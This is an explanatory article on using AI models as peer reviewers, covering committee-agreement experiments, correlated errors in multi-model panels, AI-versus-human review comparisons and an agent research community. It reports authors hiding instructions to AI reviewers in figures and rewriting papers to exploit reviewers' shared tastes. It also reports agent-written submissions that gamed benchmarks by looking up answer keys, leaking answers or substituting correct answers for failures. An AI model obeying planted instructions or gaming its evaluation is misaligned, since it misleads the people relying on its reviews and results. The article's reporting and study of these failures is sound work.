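Some researchers have reproduced the whole academic peer review process with AI models. The AI reviewers read real research papers, see the authors' rebuttals and discuss the papers, and then another model makes the decision as area chair. Research papers have no answer key, so these studies mostly measure how closely the models agree with human reviewers and with the conference's decision. Human reviewers also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement to expect from a model.

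### How often two human committees agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how often two committees agree on the same papers. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39%, so the real committees were closer to chance than to full agreement.

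The conference, by then several times larger, repeated the experiment in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. They estimate that rerunning the whole process would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence later checked whether the 2014 scores predicted how often other researchers cited the papers. After seven years, they found no correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers, but they did find a correlation among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result is another reason not to assume that a conference's decisions are correct. An AI panel whose decisions differ from the conference's on a quarter of its papers may be doing as well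 as a second human committee.

In *ReviewerToo* (2025), the open model gpt-oss-120b sorted 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, into accepted and rejected papers with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers probably had an advantage, because their scores had helped determine which papers were accepted. The model was better at checking facts and covering the literature than at judging whether a method was new or a theoretical contribution was important.

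### Eight models on one panel

Human committees combine several reviews because different people notice different problems. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a panel of models has the same advantage. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They then compared the models' judgments with recorded human judgments at four stages: the independent reviews, the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

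Individually, the eight models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agree with one another, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did best. But the eight models' combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, roughly the minimum of three reviews that ICML requires for each paper. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

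A rough calculation shows how correlation can have this effect. Suppose one model's score is typically as far off as one human's, and the errors have an average correlation of 0.35 among models and 0.10 among humans. By the same reasoning as for the effective number of voters, averaging eight models leaves (1 + 7 × 0.35) / 8, or 43%, of a single reviewer's error variance, the same as averaging 2.7 humans. Under these assumptions, even an unlimited number of models would leave 35%, while four humans would leave 32.5%.

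The eight models also overlooked many of the same problems. Even with all their reviews pooled, they missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes the limits of this measure. An automated system decided which weaknesses the models had missed, with human annotations as a check, and the models got no credit for concerns that only they raised. Some of the human criticisms may also have been mistaken or trivial, and a second group of human reviewers would have missed some of the first group's points too. The figure therefore measures how poorly the models can stand in for particular human reviewers, but it doesn't directly measure what share of real flaws they find.

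After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Similarly, agents in the debate experiments often adopted a peer's answer without improving the team's answer. The reviewers' shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores. Achieving only one of these aims is easy but not useful. For example, adding random noise to each model's scores would make the errors less correlated but the panel less accurate.

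That result is discouraging for designs that rely on mixing models. One is MoltJournal, a preprint server created by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, where agents submit, review and revise papers. Under its rules, described in *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate, and a paper's reviewers come from different model families where possible. The incentive may produce more careful reviews, but the eight models in the study by Wei and colleagues also came from different families and still made many of the same errors.

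### Preferences that a whole panel shares

Reviewers can also share a bias, which averaging can't remove. In Kohli's test, when all nine models were wrong, 51% of their errors were false reports of a contradiction between two sentences, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers.

*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes a similar pattern in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. AI reviewers agreed too much with one another about the same paper and judged different papers too similarly. Authors could exploit the reviewers' shared tastes by having a language model rewrite their papers, which could significantly raise the scores AI reviewers gave them. The position paper calls this "laundering".

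Hidden instructions are a cruder way to influence a review. Torres mentions cases collected by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research, in which authors hid instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures. Adding AI reviewers offers no protection if they all obey the same instruction, but a human who never sees the hidden text isn't affected by it.

### How a shared mistake reaches the area chair

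When every reviewer overlooks a weakness, the later stages are unlikely to catch it. The rebuttal answers the objections in the reviews, so it doesn't mention the weakness, and the discussion starts from the reviews and the rebuttal. The area chair, who is supposed to rely on the reviews, then receives several that agree. A chair who reads the paper closely could still find the flaw, but a model in that role may miss the same things the reviewers did.

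Wei and colleagues tested this stage with nine models as area chairs, and Newsroom America reported the results. All nine chairs contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. The conference had rejected one paper that all nine recommended accepting after reading the AI reviews, though most recommended rejecting it after reading the human reviews.

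Since the chairs were the same in both conditions, the reviews seem to account for the difference. But the comparison favors the human reviews, because the model chairs given them saw the same reviews that the conference's own area chairs had read before deciding. Reviews by a second, independent group of humans would be a fairer comparison. Judging by the NeurIPS experiments, model chairs given these new reviews would disagree with the conference's decisions more often than those given the original reviews.

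For the 5.8% of papers, all nine models read the conference's own reviews and reached the opposite decision. The models may have shared an error, or the conference may have made an unusual choice. Measuring agreement with the recorded decision can't show which explanation is right. The conference may also have misjudged some of the papers in the 11.2%.

### One AI review against one paid expert's

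King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about AI reviewers. They compared single reviews and chose unusually good human ones. These human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard. Before university researchers submit a paper to a journal, rapidPeer pays experts from other institutions to read the whole draft and suggest improvements. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

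The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it received the paper and the same instructions as the human reviewers, and had no tools. In the other, it had a prompt designed for it and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. Claude wrote each review separately, without seeing the human reviews.

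GPT-5.5 judged whether the AI or the human review of each paper was better, overall and on topics such as figures and tables. It first decided from the paper alone which topics were relevant, so a review couldn't lose points for ignoring figures in a paper that had none. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate.

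An AI judge may favor another model's reviews just for their writing style. Choosing a judge from a different company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. King and Worthington therefore repeated the comparison after rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and separately checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They also had former editors of major journals judge a sample of pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too. The editors' preference is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

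Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were written by AI, and rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The choice of model, prompt and human reviewers could explain much of the difference between these results. The new study used a stronger model than many earlier studies did, but it didn't measure whether the reviews led authors to write better papers.

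A reviewer that makes few incorrect claims has high precision, but it may still have low recall, meaning that it misses many flaws. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested recall by planting one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Four current models reviewed the articles. The best found the planted flaw 60.5% of the time, and the worst 17.0%.

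The models also reviewed the articles without planted flaws, and 605 of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Published articles can still have serious weaknesses, so Hamroun is too harsh in faulting the models for this on the grounds that all the articles had already passed editorial review. It is harder to justify that one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the 200 articles while another did so for all of them.

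Models that differ in strictness can still make highly correlated errors. If one model always scores papers two points lower than another, the two never give the same score but rank the papers identically. Averaging their scores shifts the scale without adding information about which paper is better.

### Why the better reviewer can make the worse panel

King and Worthington asked which of two reviews was better, while Wei and colleagues studied how much several reviews are worth together. A model's review can easily be judged the better of two even when a panel of models does badly on the measure of combined worth.

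Suppose a paper has ten real weaknesses. Each human reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing each one, independently of the other reviewers. Every AI reviewer notices the same six.

| Reviewers | Average number of weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| One human | 4.0 |
| One AI | 6.0 |
| Three humans | 7.8 |
| Three AIs, or eight | 6.0 |
| Two humans and one AI | 8.6 |

In the table, one AI review finds more than one human review, but three humans together find more than any number of AIs. The best team of three includes both kinds of reviewer, because the humans find some of what the AI misses. The actual differences will be smaller, since real models don't overlap completely and real humans aren't fully independent. Still, the example suggests that an AI review adds more to a human panel than to an AI panel. The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each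 of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review.

The two studies also evaluated reviews for different purposes. The reviewers at rapidPeer were supposed to help authors revise, not to decide whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. A review can make many sound suggestions and still be a poor guide to whether an editor should accept the paper. Wei and colleagues consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, and warn mainly against letting a panel of models score papers throughout the process without a human involved.

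Human reviewers may not remain independent, however. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same conference paper increasingly make the same points, not just use similar wording. Overlap rose even between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. Reviewers may have used AI in ways that leave no trace in the text, so the study can't determine how much of this rise AI caused. But if three reviewers all ask the same model for a list of weaknesses, their reports may give an editor little more than one opinion.

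### A research community made up of agents

Agents have also reviewed papers by other agents, whose results they could often check by running code. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a community of 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories. Over twelve weeks, the agents wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server with their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) also describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

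Most of the studies trained or examined fairly small open models, so another agent could rerun the work. The agents kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them.

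These audits are reliable but narrow. They confirm that a reported accuracy of 90% matches the output file, but not that the experiment measured what the paper describes, so a program that looked up the answers and reported 90% would pass.

One laboratory's agents founded their own publication, the Journal of Agent Research, in the final week. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When the journal ran out of credit and the referees stopped working, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One submission's program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key, another's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

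The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission. The agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The warning was useful because it named a kind of fault the agent could look for in its own files.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. Maier reports a test with 16 flawed drafts and corrected versions of the same papers. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts, a recall of 69%, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. They reacted to the topic of the weakness without telling whether the author had dealt with it, so an author gains almost nothing from disclosing a limitation to such a referee.

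A guest editor then tested 276 of the criticisms by turning them into scripts and running these on the papers' deposited data. Criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), compared with 24 of 120 (20%) for minor ones. The referees' severity ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but not reliable enough to show on their own whether a main conclusion was wrong. A criticism can also be valid without overturning the main conclusion, so these figures understate how many of the criticisms were sound.

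Running a script settles such disputes only when they are about what the data contain. The agents' most common failures were in interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect. For example, if a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65% on 100 questions, the difference isn't significant, but the method may still work. Recomputing the two percentages would not reveal the mistake, because both are right. The agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions.

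Sometimes the agents misunderstood where their data came from. In one case, a server's limit on requests caused thousands of errors, which the agents plotted as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Rerunning the plotting code would have produced the same graph, so to catch the mistake a reviewer had to open the underlying records and notice that the model had never answered.

These failures also cast doubt on the community's apparent strengths. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints without seeing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, they rated the agents' studies 2.08 points higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The first rating is hard to reconcile with how often the studies exaggerated their claims. The Gemini models read only the text, and may have rewarded cautious wording without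 checking whether the evidence supported the conclusions. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic check using text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage in the ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not score significantly differently from the human preprints.
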